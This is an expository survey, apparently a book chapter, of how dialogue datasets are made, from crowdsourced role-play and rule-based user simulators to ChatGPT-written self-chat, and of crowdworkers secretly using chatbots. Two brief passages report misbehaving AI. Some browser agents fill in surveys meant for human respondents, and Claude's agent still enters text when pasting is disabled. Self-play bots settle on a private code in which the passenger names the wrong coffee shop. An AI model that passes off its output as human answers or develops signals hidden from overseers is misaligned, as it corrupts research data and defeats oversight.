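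The limits on what users can do follow from how the software built the goals, so that part of the objection is hard to dispute. The harm to finished systems is less certain. De Vries and colleagues give examples of copied wording but don't count how often it occurs, and they say only that models trained on MultiWOZ will possibly, "perhaps even likely", have trouble with situations outside the scripts. They didn't train a system on MultiWOZ and test it on travellers.

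Assigned goals make success measurable. If the goal was a cheap hotel with parking, software can check whether the system offered one and answered the user's questions about it. Budzianowski and colleagues note that conversations from Twitter, Reddit and technical-support forums are plentiful but have no explicit goal, so systems trained on them are extremely hard to evaluate. Like Dahlbäck and colleagues, they also distrust recordings of people using existing systems. Fixed goals allow comparisons between datasets, which exposed a weakness that had not shown up on easier data. When the group trained the same type of model on both collections and gave it the correct dialogue state, it offered a suitable place in over 99 per cent of the older restaurant conversations but only about 71 per cent of MultiWOZ's.

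This defence works for comparing systems on a given set of requests, but it provides little evidence that people make those requests. Testing with live participants doesn't help if they are also given goals. When Wen and colleagues tested their restaurant system, paid workers rated 98 per cent of 245 conversations successful, but every worker was following an assigned task. Researchers outside companies also had few alternatives. As de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, firms rarely release logs of real use, for reasons of privacy and commercial value.

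One proposed compromise is to collect real conversations for testing first and leave the training data artificial for now. A small set of conversations with people who actually want the service would cost much less than collecting ten thousand, and it would show whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, which scoring against MultiWOZ can't. In the standard procedure, the model receives the human wizard's earlier replies and produces only the next step. If the model would have booked the wrong hotel two turns earlier, the recorded conversation continues as though it hadn't.

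## Machines Talking to Machines: software plans the conversation and people reword it

The MultiWOZ team collected conversations first and then struggled to label what each message meant. In 2018 a team at Google reversed the order with a method called Machines Talking to Machines (M2M), which starts with the labels. Two programs, one acting as the user and the other as the assistant, plan a conversation as a series of labelled actions, and crowdworkers then rewrite the plan in ordinary English. The team named the planning stage "dialogue self-play" after programs that learned Go by playing against themselves, but M2M's programs follow hand-written rules and don't learn from each other.

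### From a database to a plan

*Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* describes a method that requires the developer of a new booking service to provide a schema and an interface through which software can search the service's database. The schema lists slots that match the database's columns, such as cuisine, price range and number of people. The rest of the method works unchanged for any service that amounts to filling in a form, but not for reading out a recipe or answering questions about a document.

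The software then creates a scenario with a goal and a user profile. For each slot, it picks at random how strict the imaginary user will be. The user may insist on a comedy, accept either a comedy or an action film, prefer a comedy but take something else, or not care. Some values don't exist in the database, so some goals are impossible to meet. The profile is a set of probabilities for habits such as giving several constraints in one message or changing the goal when nothing matches. The team chose the range of profiles by hand.

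Next, the user bot and the system bot take turns. The user bot picks each action from the goal, the profile and the conversation so far. The system bot is a finite-state machine, a program that moves between fixed stages by fixed rules. It collects preferences, searches the database, offers what it finds, lets the user revise the request or ask for details, and completes the booking. The exchange ends when the user bot has met its goals or the conversation reaches a maximum length.

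Templates turn each action into a stiff sentence, because crowdworkers might not understand the notation. A worker sees the whole conversation and rewrites every line, and several workers receive the same plan so that the wording varies. Two workers then check whether each new sentence means the same as the original, and the software drops it if either worker says it doesn't. To label the slot values, the software searches for the exact words. If someone changed "between 5pm and 8pm" to "some time in the evening", the search fails and two workers mark the phrase. The whole process, including training a model on the result, can take less than eight hours.

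### Dinner after the film

In one published example, the user has just bought two tickets for *Inside Out* and now needs a restaurant. The user bot's action is

inform(intent = find_restaurant, meal = dinner, location = near the theatre).

The template produces "Find restaurant with meal is dinner and location is near the theatre", which the crowdworker rewrites as "I want to get dinner at a restaurant near the theatre."

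The system bot then requests a cuisine and a price range. The user bot answers with three values, which the template renders as: "Cuisine is I don't care and price range is moderate and rating is high." In the worker's version, any cuisine will do and the price should be moderate, but the assistant should "make sure it has a high rating". The system bot offers First Wok and Lucy's Grill. The user bot chooses First Wok for after the film, and the system bot asks it to confirm a table for two at eight. The worker rewrites the template reply, "Agree.", as "That is correct", and the system bot confirms the booking.

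The finished text reads well, and every message had its label before anyone wrote it. But the worker added "make sure" to a template that contained only "rating is high", which doesn't show whether the goal was strict or flexible about ratings. The added emphasis is therefore the worker's style and not evidence of how much diners care about ratings.

### A stack of things to say

M2M's user bot is a modified version of a simulator that Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues at Cambridge University published in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. They wanted to train a spoken tourist-information system by trial and error, which takes on the order of ten thousand conversations. Recorded collections typically had about a thousand, and they had no working system with which to record more.

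Their simulated user has a state S made up of an agenda A and a goal G:

S = (A, G), where G = (C, R).

C holds the constraints, such as a central bar that serves beer, and R holds the requests, such as the bar's name, address and phone number. The agenda is a stack, a list that software adds to and removes from at the top. At first it holds, from top to bottom, one action for each constraint, one for each request, and a goodbye. The simulator produces a message by taking the top n actions off the stack, where n is random and usually small. After each reply from the system, it pushes new actions onto the top and removes any that are no longer needed.

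| System's message | Change to the agenda | Actions taken off the top |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user | Starting agenda: bar, beer, central; name, address, phone; goodbye | Bar; beer |
| Mishears "beer" as wine and asks about price | Adds "cheap", then a correction above it | Correction: beer, not wine |
| Checks that the user wants beer | Adds "yes" | Yes; cheap; central |
| Recommends a bar and says where it is | Removes the requests for name and address | Phone |
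| Gives the number | Only goodbye remains | Goodbye |

The original goal didn't mention price. The simulator added "cheap" because the system asked, but kept that answer on the stack until it had made the correction about wine. Goals can also change when nothing in the database fits. Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities of such changes by hand because they had no data to estimate them. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) objects to the common description of this simulator as rule-based, because the agenda is a probabilistic framework. The objection is fair, but hand-set probabilities are still a designer's guess about users. The agenda-driven approach is still in use, for example in *ARGUS* (2026).

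The Cambridge system trained on 60,000 simulated conversations, earning 20 points for each success and losing one point per turn. Its scores levelled off after about 25,000 conversations. Forty people then tried it, and it recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 conversations (90.6 per cent), even though its speech recognition had a word error rate of about 30 per cent. Rough guesses about users were evidently good enough to train a usable system. However, as in Wen and colleagues' restaurant test, the participants had assigned tasks, all of which had a solution.

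### How varied were the planned conversations?

The Google team released about 3,000 M2M conversations about restaurants and films. To test whether they were more varied than existing data, it compared 1,116 of the restaurant conversations with 1,611 from DSTC2. The team presents M2M as an alternative to Wizard-of-Oz role-play, but DSTC2 contains no such role-play. Its conversations come from paid Mechanical Turk workers who phoned automated restaurant services, some of which used a deliberately degraded speech recogniser (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014, *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge*). Callers to such services probably repeated themselves a good deal.

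| Measure | DSTC2 | M2M restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words, divided by all words | 0.0049 | 0.0092 |
| Distinct word pairs, divided by all words | 0.0177 | 0.0670 |
| Distinct pairs of successive actions, divided by turns | 0.098 | 0.265 |
| Distinct whole plans, divided by conversations | 0.924 | 0.929 |

The first row is misleading because DSTC2 contains twice as much text, and longer texts repeat common words more often. Converting the ratios back to counts gives about 980 distinct words for DSTC2 and 920 for M2M, so M2M's vocabulary was a little smaller. M2M's other advantages hold up better. It has about 6,700 distinct word pairs to DSTC2's 3,500, and about 1,640 distinct pairs of actions to 1,150, from half as much text.

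People who reworded a plan used a much narrower vocabulary than people who role-played and wrote their own messages. A later Google paper, *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019), reports 1,008 distinct words in 1,500 M2M training conversations and 2,142 in only 600 conversations from WOZ 2.0, in which crowdworkers role-played restaurant enquiries. Names and times don't explain the gap, since M2M has more slot values than WOZ 2.0 (138 against 99). Crowdworkers still rated M2M's user turns about 4.7 out of 5 for naturalness, but they didn't rate any other dataset for comparison.

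### Testing the trained assistant on people

In *Bootstrapping a Neural Conversational Agent with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018), Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues trained an assistant on the M2M film bookings, then gave one version 10,000 practice conversations with the simulator. They tested both versions in 100 conversations with the simulator and 100 with people. The extra practice improved ratings in both settings, but both versions scored lower with people, who used wordings and conversation paths missing from the training data. Part of the gap may come from the raters, because outside readers scored the simulated conversations while the live participants scored their own. These participants were also assigned bookings to make. Gao and colleagues call the gap between simulators and humans the major limitation of training on simulated users.

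An earlier Facebook project gives some idea of how much simpler simulated customers can be than real ones. Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, generated restaurant bookings from 43 sentence patterns for the user and 20 for the assistant. The simulated user had a 25 per cent chance of accepting each restaurant the assistant offered. The researchers also had about 4,000 chats from a real concierge service, whose customers wanted recommendations as well as bookings, wandered off the subject and made typing errors. The best trained model picked the right reply 96.1 per cent of the time in complete simulated bookings. On the concierge chats, the same type of model did so 16.7 per cent of the time, even though the right reply only had to be among its top ten choices.

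The second model had trained on concierge chats, so this wasn't a failure to transfer from simulation to reality. That model also had nearly three times as many replies to choose from. The result mainly shows that the simulated task was far easier. Bordes and colleagues point out that the methods they tested ranked in the same order on both kinds of data, and conclude that simulated conversations are useful for comparing methods.

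### Scaling up to forty-five services

Google used the M2M method on a larger scale for its Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, designed for assistants that must work with many different online services. Rastogi and Khaitan (2019) write in *Introducing the Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset for Conversational Assistants* that the team first had pairs of people talk in the Wizard-of-Oz style. The team had trouble getting consistent labels and switched to a simulator, which also reduced the time and cost considerably. The training set has 16,142 conversations in 16 domains, about twice as many conversations as MultiWOZ. For the whole dataset, the team built 45 imitation services and filled them with real places and films from Freebase, a public database. Several services may cover the same domain with different slots and rules, and the test conversations include services absent from the training data.

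Each scenario is a sequence of up to five tasks, such as finding a film, booking dinner and ordering a taxi. The team wrote more than 200 scenarios for the training set. The crowdworkers had less freedom than in M2M. Software chose even the form of a slot value, such as "LA" or "Los Angeles", and the one person who reworded each conversation had to repeat every value exactly so that software could find it automatically.

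Rastogi and colleagues argue that this is a better way to build such a dataset than role-play because labelling errors are rare, unlike in MultiWOZ, rewording is easier than labelling, and the designers can include whatever paths they want. To keep the conversations natural, the team used MultiWOZ and WOZ 2.0 as guides when designing the simulator, so its pattern for a normal conversation came partly from crowdworkers who were themselves following scripts. The team didn't compare the naturalness of the finished conversations with that of other datasets.

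Some workers made up reasons for the requests. One user wants a concert because "My best friend and his family are coming to visit", and another needs a bus ticket because a buddy is getting married. The simulator's actions cannot represent these motives, so the motives don't affect the rest of the conversation. The first user turns down two concerts, switches to baseball and orders three tickets, enough for the user, the friend and only one member of the friend's family.

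### What the plan can't contain

The accurate labels and the control over rare events are real advantages. A developer who wants a thousand failed bookings can generate them. But the user bot can take only programmed actions, so it covers rare behaviour only if a developer has thought of it. Kelley, by contrast, learned that people might write "ending after 6/83" because a participant typed it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limit but reply that a consumer product needs to handle the most important interactions reliably more than it needs surprising conversations. They add that hand-built chatbots already contain assumptions about users, which a simulator at least makes explicit, and that the assistant can learn the rest from real customers after launch. This defence is reasonable for a company with customers but much weaker for a public dataset, because the frequencies in the data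 reflect the designers' settings and researchers who train on it may never launch a product.

Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, raise the more basic objection that, in the domains that interest them, anyone who can hand-build a user simulator might as well hand-build the assistant and skip the training. M2M's assistant is in fact hand-built, and the trained model learns to imitate it. Unlike the hand-built assistant, the model can read ordinary English, which it learns from the crowdworkers' sentences.

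Arkhangorodsky and colleagues instead let both bots learn from scratch, in a toy task where a passenger names one of two coffee shops and a driver goes there. The bots sometimes settled on a private code in which the passenger named the wrong shop and the driver went to the right one. This happened in 3 of 100 runs with one training method and 16 of 100 with another. M2M avoids this problem because its actions have fixed meanings.

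Software can also plan events without planning the user's response. In *STAR* (Mosig, Mehri and Kober, 2020), pairs of crowdworkers chatted live while a program occasionally sent instructions to the worker playing the user, such as to change their mind or tell a joke. One message announced that a burst water pipe had closed the user's hotel for the night, and the worker decided how to respond. The vocabulary of STAR's users was 3.6 times as large as that of MultiWOZ's users, though some of the difference comes from STAR covering almost twice as many domains.

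M2M could also produce user turns without anyone writing new ones. It stored the crowdworkers' sentences by the action each expressed, so the simulator could choose an action and then retrieve a matching sentence. Shah and colleagues used this method for their assistant's 10,000 practice conversations. By 2018, software was selecting what simulated users asked for and how they responded, several years before language models began writing their messages too.

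## ChatGPT's trainers and crowdworkers who use chatbots: human and model writing mixed

In M2M, software generated the content of each turn and people supplied the wording. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it described nearly the reverse. According to OpenAI (2022), its trainers wrote conversations in which they "played both sides", user and assistant, with a model suggesting text to help them compose their responses. The company used these conversations for supervised fine-tuning, along with the data used to train InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed single instructions. It first converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form.

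The account doesn't give the number of trainers or conversations, or how often trainers kept a suggestion. In pilot studies for *Doing Personal LAPS*, Joko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rewrite model-drafted messages for conversations about recipes and films, but the workers tended to copy the drafts. OpenAI's trainers may have been more conscientious, and a suggestion is easier to ignore than a draft, so this result is only weak evidence of what happened with ChatGPT.

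### One person writing both sides

Researchers had already asked individual people to write both sides of a conversation, which they called a self-dialogue. (In self-chat, models write both sides.) Fainberg, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Talking to myself*, paid 2,717 Mechanical Turk workers to invent 24,283 conversations about films, music, sport and fashion. In one of them, the worker has the first speaker recommend two Ed Sheeran songs, "Galway Girl" and "Nancy Mulligan", and the second reply, "I haven't even heard of those."

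For comparison, the group paired workers for 618 live chats. Waiting for a partner was tedious, and many people left. Some of those who remained finished the chat by imagining the other side, so only about a third of the collection had two people talking from beginning to end. Fainberg and colleagues also judged the self-dialogues better overall. Most of the live chats either needed many clarifications or had a participant with little to say about the topic.

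Whether clarifications are a defect depends on what the data is for. In one live chat, a Packers fan claims that the Packers have won the most championships and a Steelers fan disagrees. After ten messages and a web search, they discover that the Steelers fan is counting only Super Bowls and the Packers fan is including earlier titles. The exchange is tiresome to read, which is a problem because the researchers were building a chatbot for sociable conversation. But an assistant has to handle this kind of confusion, and a single author writing both sides would have known from the start which titles each fan meant.

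*Taskmaster-1* (Byrne, Krishnamoorthi and colleagues, 2019) collected spoken and written conversations about the same six errands, such as ordering pizza and booking film tickets. In the 5,507 spoken conversations, crowdworkers talked to a supposed digital assistant, while a trained agent typed the replies and software read them aloud. For the 7,708 written ones, a worker imagined phoning an assistant and wrote both sides of the call. Each written conversation cost about a sixth as much as a spoken one. The written conversations also used more varied language, with 17,275 distinct words in a sample of 5,000, against 13,490 in as many spoken ones, though the small pool of trained agents in the spoken conversations probably repeated themselves.

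The workers were good at inventing problems when asked. In one self-dialogue, two films sell out and the customer gives up on going. According to Byrne and colleagues, however, they couldn't reproduce the hesitations and more complicated errors of the spoken calls, and they never produced a misunderstanding that led to frustration. In a spoken example, the customer names the wrong cinema, corrects it to the AMC in Neshaminy, and has to spell the town for the agent. A worker writing both parts has no reason to make the agent ask for a spelling.

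Private information disappears for the same reason. A trainer who writes both sides of the conversation in which Ines looks for a train knows about the father's walking frame, so the assistant may offer the direct train immediately. The reply looks excellent, but it depends on a fact the assistant couldn't have known. A model trained on many such replies gets practice in guessing but little in asking. Joko and colleagues likewise argue that one person playing both roles can't show an assistant discovering preferences it doesn't know, so fewer clarifications occur.

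OpenAI reported that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when, ideally, it would have asked. Having trainers play both user and assistant may have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the problem to this, and there are other possible causes. OpenAI had collected the InstructGPT data to train a model to answer one instruction at a time, and people ranking single replies may prefer an answer over a clarifying question.

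OpenAI did identify a related problem, which comes from trainers and the model knowing different things. If a trainer knows the date of an obscure treaty and puts it in the answer, fine-tuning pushes the model to state a date just as confidently, whether or not it learned the right one. If it hadn't, the best answer might have been that it didn't know.

At the next stage of training, trainers again had a second party to talk to, the chatbot itself. OpenAI picked one of its messages at random and generated alternatives, and trainers ranked them. The chatbot's replies could now miss what a trainer meant. But the trainers still had no use for the answers, and they preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive. OpenAI gives this preference as one reason ChatGPT was so wordy.

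### OpenAssistant: volunteers and branching conversations

OpenAI didn't publish its trainers' conversations. The open project OpenAssistant set out to produce a public equivalent with volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages, mainly English and Spanish, from more than 13,500 people.

The volunteers worked one message at a time, as MultiWOZ's crowdworkers had, but their conversations branched. An opening prompt forms the root of a tree. Several people can reply to it, others can continue from any of those replies, and each path down from the root is a valid conversation. Volunteers also rated messages for qualities such as helpfulness and rudeness, and ranked alternative replies to the same message, so one tree supplied both example responses and preference data. Most of the trees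 contain no dialogue, since 52,159 of the 66,497 are an opening prompt that nobody had answered. The 10,968 finished trees hold 92,365 messages, or about eight each.

This design again let different people write the request and the reply, but it didn't keep the same person in the user's role. Whoever wrote the next user turn could ask for clarification, change the original request or take the conversation somewhere else, and the instructions for this task stressed variety. A volunteer who continued Ines's conversation would have read her request for a train without knowing about the hospital appointment. People who write later user turns in a tree like this one may therefore know too little about the user's goal, which is the opposite of the problem in self-dialogue, where the person writing the assistant's turns knows too much about it.

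The contributors were also an unusual group. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1 per cent were men, and the median age was 26. Kilcher and colleagues recruited them through the project's chat server, which favours the most active members. This bias matters less because a small number of very active people wrote a large part of the dataset. The volunteers could ask whatever they liked, so their prompts are probably closer to real interests than MultiWOZ's scripted hotel bookings. However, those interests are largely those of young men who follow open-source machine learning.

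The team used the rankings to train reward models, but reinforcement learning with those models didn't produce the uniform improvement that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's rankings compared outputs from its own model, whereas OpenAssistant's compared replies written by people. A reward model trained on one kind of text may score the other inaccurately.

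The total also includes 8,576 model-written messages, which the project labels synthetic. The organisers tried to stop people copying answers from elsewhere, but concede that some contributors may have used automated tools. The contributors were volunteers who could gain only points and a place on a leaderboard, whereas crowdworkers have a financial reason to use such tools because they earn more by finishing faster.

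### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether crowdworkers were using chatbots to do their work. Around 1 June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 experiment on how information degrades as people pass it along, for which a ChatGPT summary would have been useless. The team collected 46 usable summaries from 44 workers.

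They looked for model use in two ways. First, they trained a text classifier on human summaries from the 2019 experiment and on summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It was right 99 per cent of the time on summaries held back from training. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as synthetic with a probability cut-off of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) with a cut-off of 98 per cent. The published estimate that 33–46 per cent of workers used a language model comes from these two results. Because the sample is small, the uncertainty is wider than that range. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 20 to 45 per cent for the lower figure and from 31 to 61 per cent for the higher.

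Second, they recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting, and used them to check the classifier. Workers typed only five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Pasting alone was not good evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted sentences from the abstract and rearranged them. Pasted summaries that shared hardly any continuous text with the abstract were more suspicious. The classifier, which had no information about pasting, labelled 10 of these 13 summaries as synthetic. The two methods support each other, although five typed summaries are weak evidence that false alarms are rare.

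### Asking workers not to do it

In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) recruited workers through Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. In July 2023 they gave 168 workers the same kind of task, with no instructions about chatbots, and estimated the rate of chatbot use at around 30 per cent. They then divided 720 more workers among nine conditions, which combined three wordings of the request with three levels of difficulty in copying text. Some workers saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy its text, and others couldn't copy or paste at all.

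Five of the nine conditions show how much the answer depends on the measure. The classifier column gives average probabilities, while the last column counts only near-certain cases, such as impossibly fast work or pasted text containing traces of ChatGPT's web page.

| Condition | Classifier | Workers who admitted it | Near-certain signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no barrier | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
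| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Copying and pasting disabled | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Direct request, abstract as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| Direct request, copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

By the classifier's estimate, a request and a barrier together cut chatbot use by nearly half, while either one alone did much less. A direct request alone reduced admissions far more than estimated use, so some workers may have become less willing to admit using a chatbot, though each condition had only about 80 people. Disabling paste also makes chatbot use harder to detect, because it removes one of the best clues. The zero in the bottom right corner therefore doesn't mean that nobody used a chatbot.

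The summaries labelled synthetic kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than those labelled human (40.1 per cent against 31.2 per cent), but they were also much more alike. A dataset builder who needs accurate assistant turns might accept less variety in exchange for accuracy, but for user turns, variety is a large part of what the builder is paying for. Veselovsky and colleagues also warn that such uniformity may harm models later trained on the text, a risk studied directly in research on model collapse.

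### Prolific and Mechanical Turk two years later

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared Prolific and Mechanical Turk by surveying 250 people about privacy and drones in July and August 2025 and recording how they filled in the form. They suspected respondents of using a model if they copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted once for every open question, or admitted using one. On the basic five-minute version, these rules flagged 8 per cent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

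Prolific may not have improved much since 2023, despite that year's higher estimate of about 30 per cent. That estimate came from a classifier, while Xu and Malkin relied mostly on detecting pasting, and the tasks differed too. The closest equivalent in the earlier study is the share of unrestricted Prolific workers who showed near-certain signs, which was 10.9 per cent. The gap between the platforms is more reliable, since both groups took the same survey under the same rules. Some Mechanical Turk respondents may also have been working together, since 40.8 per cent of them came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

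Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the estimate to at least 27.5 per cent, but almost three in ten respondents then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked to avoid AI triggered the rules, but only four people in the comparison group did, so the difference could easily be chance.

Answers to one survey question show how model use can distort data about people's values. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected model users chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 respondents did. Those respondents most often named someone close to them, such as a relative who had died. Suspected users were also more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces like bedrooms, but this could be due to careless clicking, because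 they also did worse on a simple comprehension question.

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested AI agents that operate a web browser. Gemini refused the survey in all 90 attempts. Claude completed some versions but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request for human answers. Perplexity's agent completed 7 of 30 surveys with that request. The request stopped Claude's agent, but disabling pasting did not prevent it from entering text. A new release could change either result.

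### How far detection can go

Researchers who collect text from crowdworkers mostly know about the problem. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen responses they believed a model had written. This figure counts researchers, so it doesn't show what share of responses came from models. It may be too high, because people worried about the issue were probably more willing to take part, or too low, because some of the other 56 may not have looked. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

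Of the 44, 28 had noticed a machine-like writing style and 28 had noticed suspiciously fast work. Speed is a doubtful clue, since Xu and Malkin's suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only five of the 44 had used automatic detectors. More than half excluded the suspect responses, but six kept them without special treatment.

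Their caution about detectors is justified. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) used language models to identify machine-written answers in seven surveys, four of them from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 6 per cent of answers in the older surveys and 31 per cent in the newer ones. That looks like a real increase, though the surveys covered different subjects. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the stronger models, each flagged an average of more than 40 per cent of the 2021 answers, so a researcher who used either model to clean those surveys would have discarded many genuine answers.

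The classifier in the summarisation studies did much better because its makers trained it for one task, using human examples from before ChatGPT and model examples made from the same instructions. A new dialogue project would rarely have matching human text that old. Even an accurate detector might not distinguish a worker who used a chatbot to correct their grammar from one who had it write everything, though only the second has withheld their own view.

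### Summaries, surveys and live dialogue

None of these studies measured conversations. Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarisation partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they caution that the rate of model use may not carry over to other tasks. The rate may well be lower in live chat, at least in the user turns, because a partner is waiting and turns such as "No good. anything direct?" are often shorter than the instructions a worker would have to give a chatbot to produce them. Assistant turns are longer, and workers in Fainberg and colleagues' paired chats took 37 seconds on average to respond, which is enough time to consult a chatbot.

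Self-dialogues seem more exposed to chatbot use, because the worker has no partner and the instructions already read like a prompt. Byrne and colleagues told their workers to write the conversation "that would happen between you and your assistant", and a worker today could paste that into a chatbot unchanged. OpenAI's trainers also wrote both sides of their conversations, so they used one of the easiest formats to hand over to a model.

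### What "human-written" guarantees

The label "human-written" is most reliable for datasets that predate chatbots capable of doing the crowdworkers' task, such as MultiWOZ and Persona-Chat, which appeared in 2018. For data collected since late 2022, it normally means only that a person submitted the text. Keystroke records can strengthen the evidence that a person wrote it, but they can't rule out someone retyping a chatbot's answer from another window.

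An accurate label may still not fully describe how conversations were written. Joko and colleagues fairly describe their 1,406 finished conversations as human-written, because after the pilots they had workers compose every message and express their own tastes in food and films. But the workers received suggestions from GPT-3.5 Turbo on what the assistant should ask next. OpenAssistant's description of its corpus as human-generated also covers the 8,576 synthetic messages. The Ed Sheeran conversation is entirely human-written, but one person wrote all of it.

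A more useful record would state who chose the goal, whether one person or two wrote the messages, what suggestions they saw and when they wrote. Keeping it would take little effort. Without it, a buyer of crowdsourced dialogue may be paying human rates for a chatbot's text. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that anyone content with such text could prompt the model directly for less. By the spring of 2023, some developers were openly doing this, using ChatGPT to write both the user's and the assistant's messages.

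## Baize and UltraChat: ChatGPT plays both user and assistant

Language models wrote single exchanges before they wrote whole conversations. Self-Instruct (Yizhong Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts with a small set of human-written tasks. A model reads a few of them, writes new instructions and responses in the same style, and adds these to the pool of examples for the next round (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, *RefGPT*, 2023). Alpaca, a Stanford project, used this method with Text-Davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, to turn 175 seed tasks into 52,000 instruction-response pairs. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA, a base model from Meta, performed almost as well as Text-Davinci-003 after training on these pairs. But every pair ended after one reply, so the data contained no follow-up messages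 from users.

### Baize: one prompt for the whole transcript

In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) moved from single exchanges to conversations. They took about 55,000 general questions from Quora and as many programming questions from Stack Overflow. They prompted ChatGPT with each question to write a complete transcript, including both the human's messages and the assistant's. This method, which they called self-chat, produced 111,500 conversations for about $100 in OpenAI fees.

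The prompt is only a few sentences long, but its rules exclude a good deal of what real users do:

| Rule in the prompt | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| The two speakers chat about the seed topic | Changing the subject, or arriving with two errands |
| The human asks questions about related topics or the earlier conversation | Complaints, corrections and refusals |
| The human stops "when they have no more question" | Giving up because the answers are useless |
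| The assistant "tries not to ask questions" | Clarifying questions, and the details a user would give in reply |

The last rule may have kept ChatGPT from ending every reply with an offer of more help. It also means the imaginary user seldom has to explain anything.

In a published example, the seed question is how to fix a Google Play Store account that isn't working. The human reports this problem, and the assistant suggests checking the internet connection, clearing the app's stored data and reinstalling the app. The human then asks how to clear the data, whether doing so will delete anything, and what to do if it doesn't work. The assistant answers the last question by suggesting a reinstall again. The conversation reads smoothly, but the human never tries any of the suggestions. Someone with a broken account would probably have come back with an error message. The assistant also never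 finds out what is wrong with the account. Crowdworkers' self-dialogues, in which one author writes both parts, have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the assistant's replies were shorter than those ChatGPT gives when asked a question directly. For a second version of the data, they had ChatGPT write each assistant reply in a separate request, and the average length per turn in the Quora conversations grew about fourfold.

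Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on the conversations, which took nine hours on a single graphics processor for the smallest model. A later version of Baize wrote four responses to each Quora question. ChatGPT, which had already written both the user and assistant turns, ranked the responses, and the model trained on the top-ranked one. GPT-4 then scored the finished models on 80 questions and rated the larger Baize about level with Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on conversations that real ChatGPT users had shared online. Xu and colleagues caution that GPT-4 favoured long answers and whichever answer it read first, and they consider human evaluation more reliable.

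### UltraChat: separate models for user and assistant

Ding and colleagues built a much larger collection, UltraChat, with 1,468,352 conversations. They passed messages between two instances of ChatGPT, one prompted to behave like a user and the other simply answering.

UltraChat did not generate whole transcripts at once because the results were satisfactory but uninformative. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's rankings of its replies, and the UltraChat paper argues that a transcript written in one go doesn't benefit from that training. It compares two conversations that open with the same question about the benefits and risks of coffee. In the single transcript, the assistant answers in a short paragraph and the user asks how much coffee counts as moderate. In UltraChat, the assistant gives long lists of benefits, risks and tips, and the user replies that morning coffee sometimes makes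 them "feel a bit jittery". The UltraChat user sounds more like a person with a problem, although this is only one pair of examples.

Even with two instances, the user model tended to start acting as an assistant when it received only the conversation so far. Ding and colleagues therefore added prompts that gave it various personalities, and in conversations about writing they kept reminding it of the piece it was supposed to request. Afterwards they filtered out overly polite messages such as "Thank you", along with the assistant's "You're welcome". This made the user turns less servile, but real users do sometimes thank an assistant, so the filter may only have replaced too many thanks with too few.

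They put most of their effort into the opening lines, which they divided into three sectors:

- **Questions about the world.** ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then questions about every subtopic. It also wrote questions about the 10,000 Wikidata entries that appear most often in Wikipedia. The team kept about 500,000 questions.
- **Creating text.** ChatGPT wrote instructions for 20 kinds of writing, and expanded about 80 per cent of them into more detailed ones.
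- **Working on existing text.** ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each of a set of web texts, such as to summarise or translate it. The paper gives 10,000 texts and 500,000 opening lines, which can't both be right. A set of 100,000 texts would fit the total.

At least two thirds of the first sector's 500,000 questions must have come from the Wikidata list. Each of the 1,500 subtopics could yield at most 10 questions plus 10 variations on each, or 110, for a total of 165,000. A subject's share of this sector therefore depends largely on how often Wikipedia mentions it, which is a poor measure of how often people ask an assistant about it.

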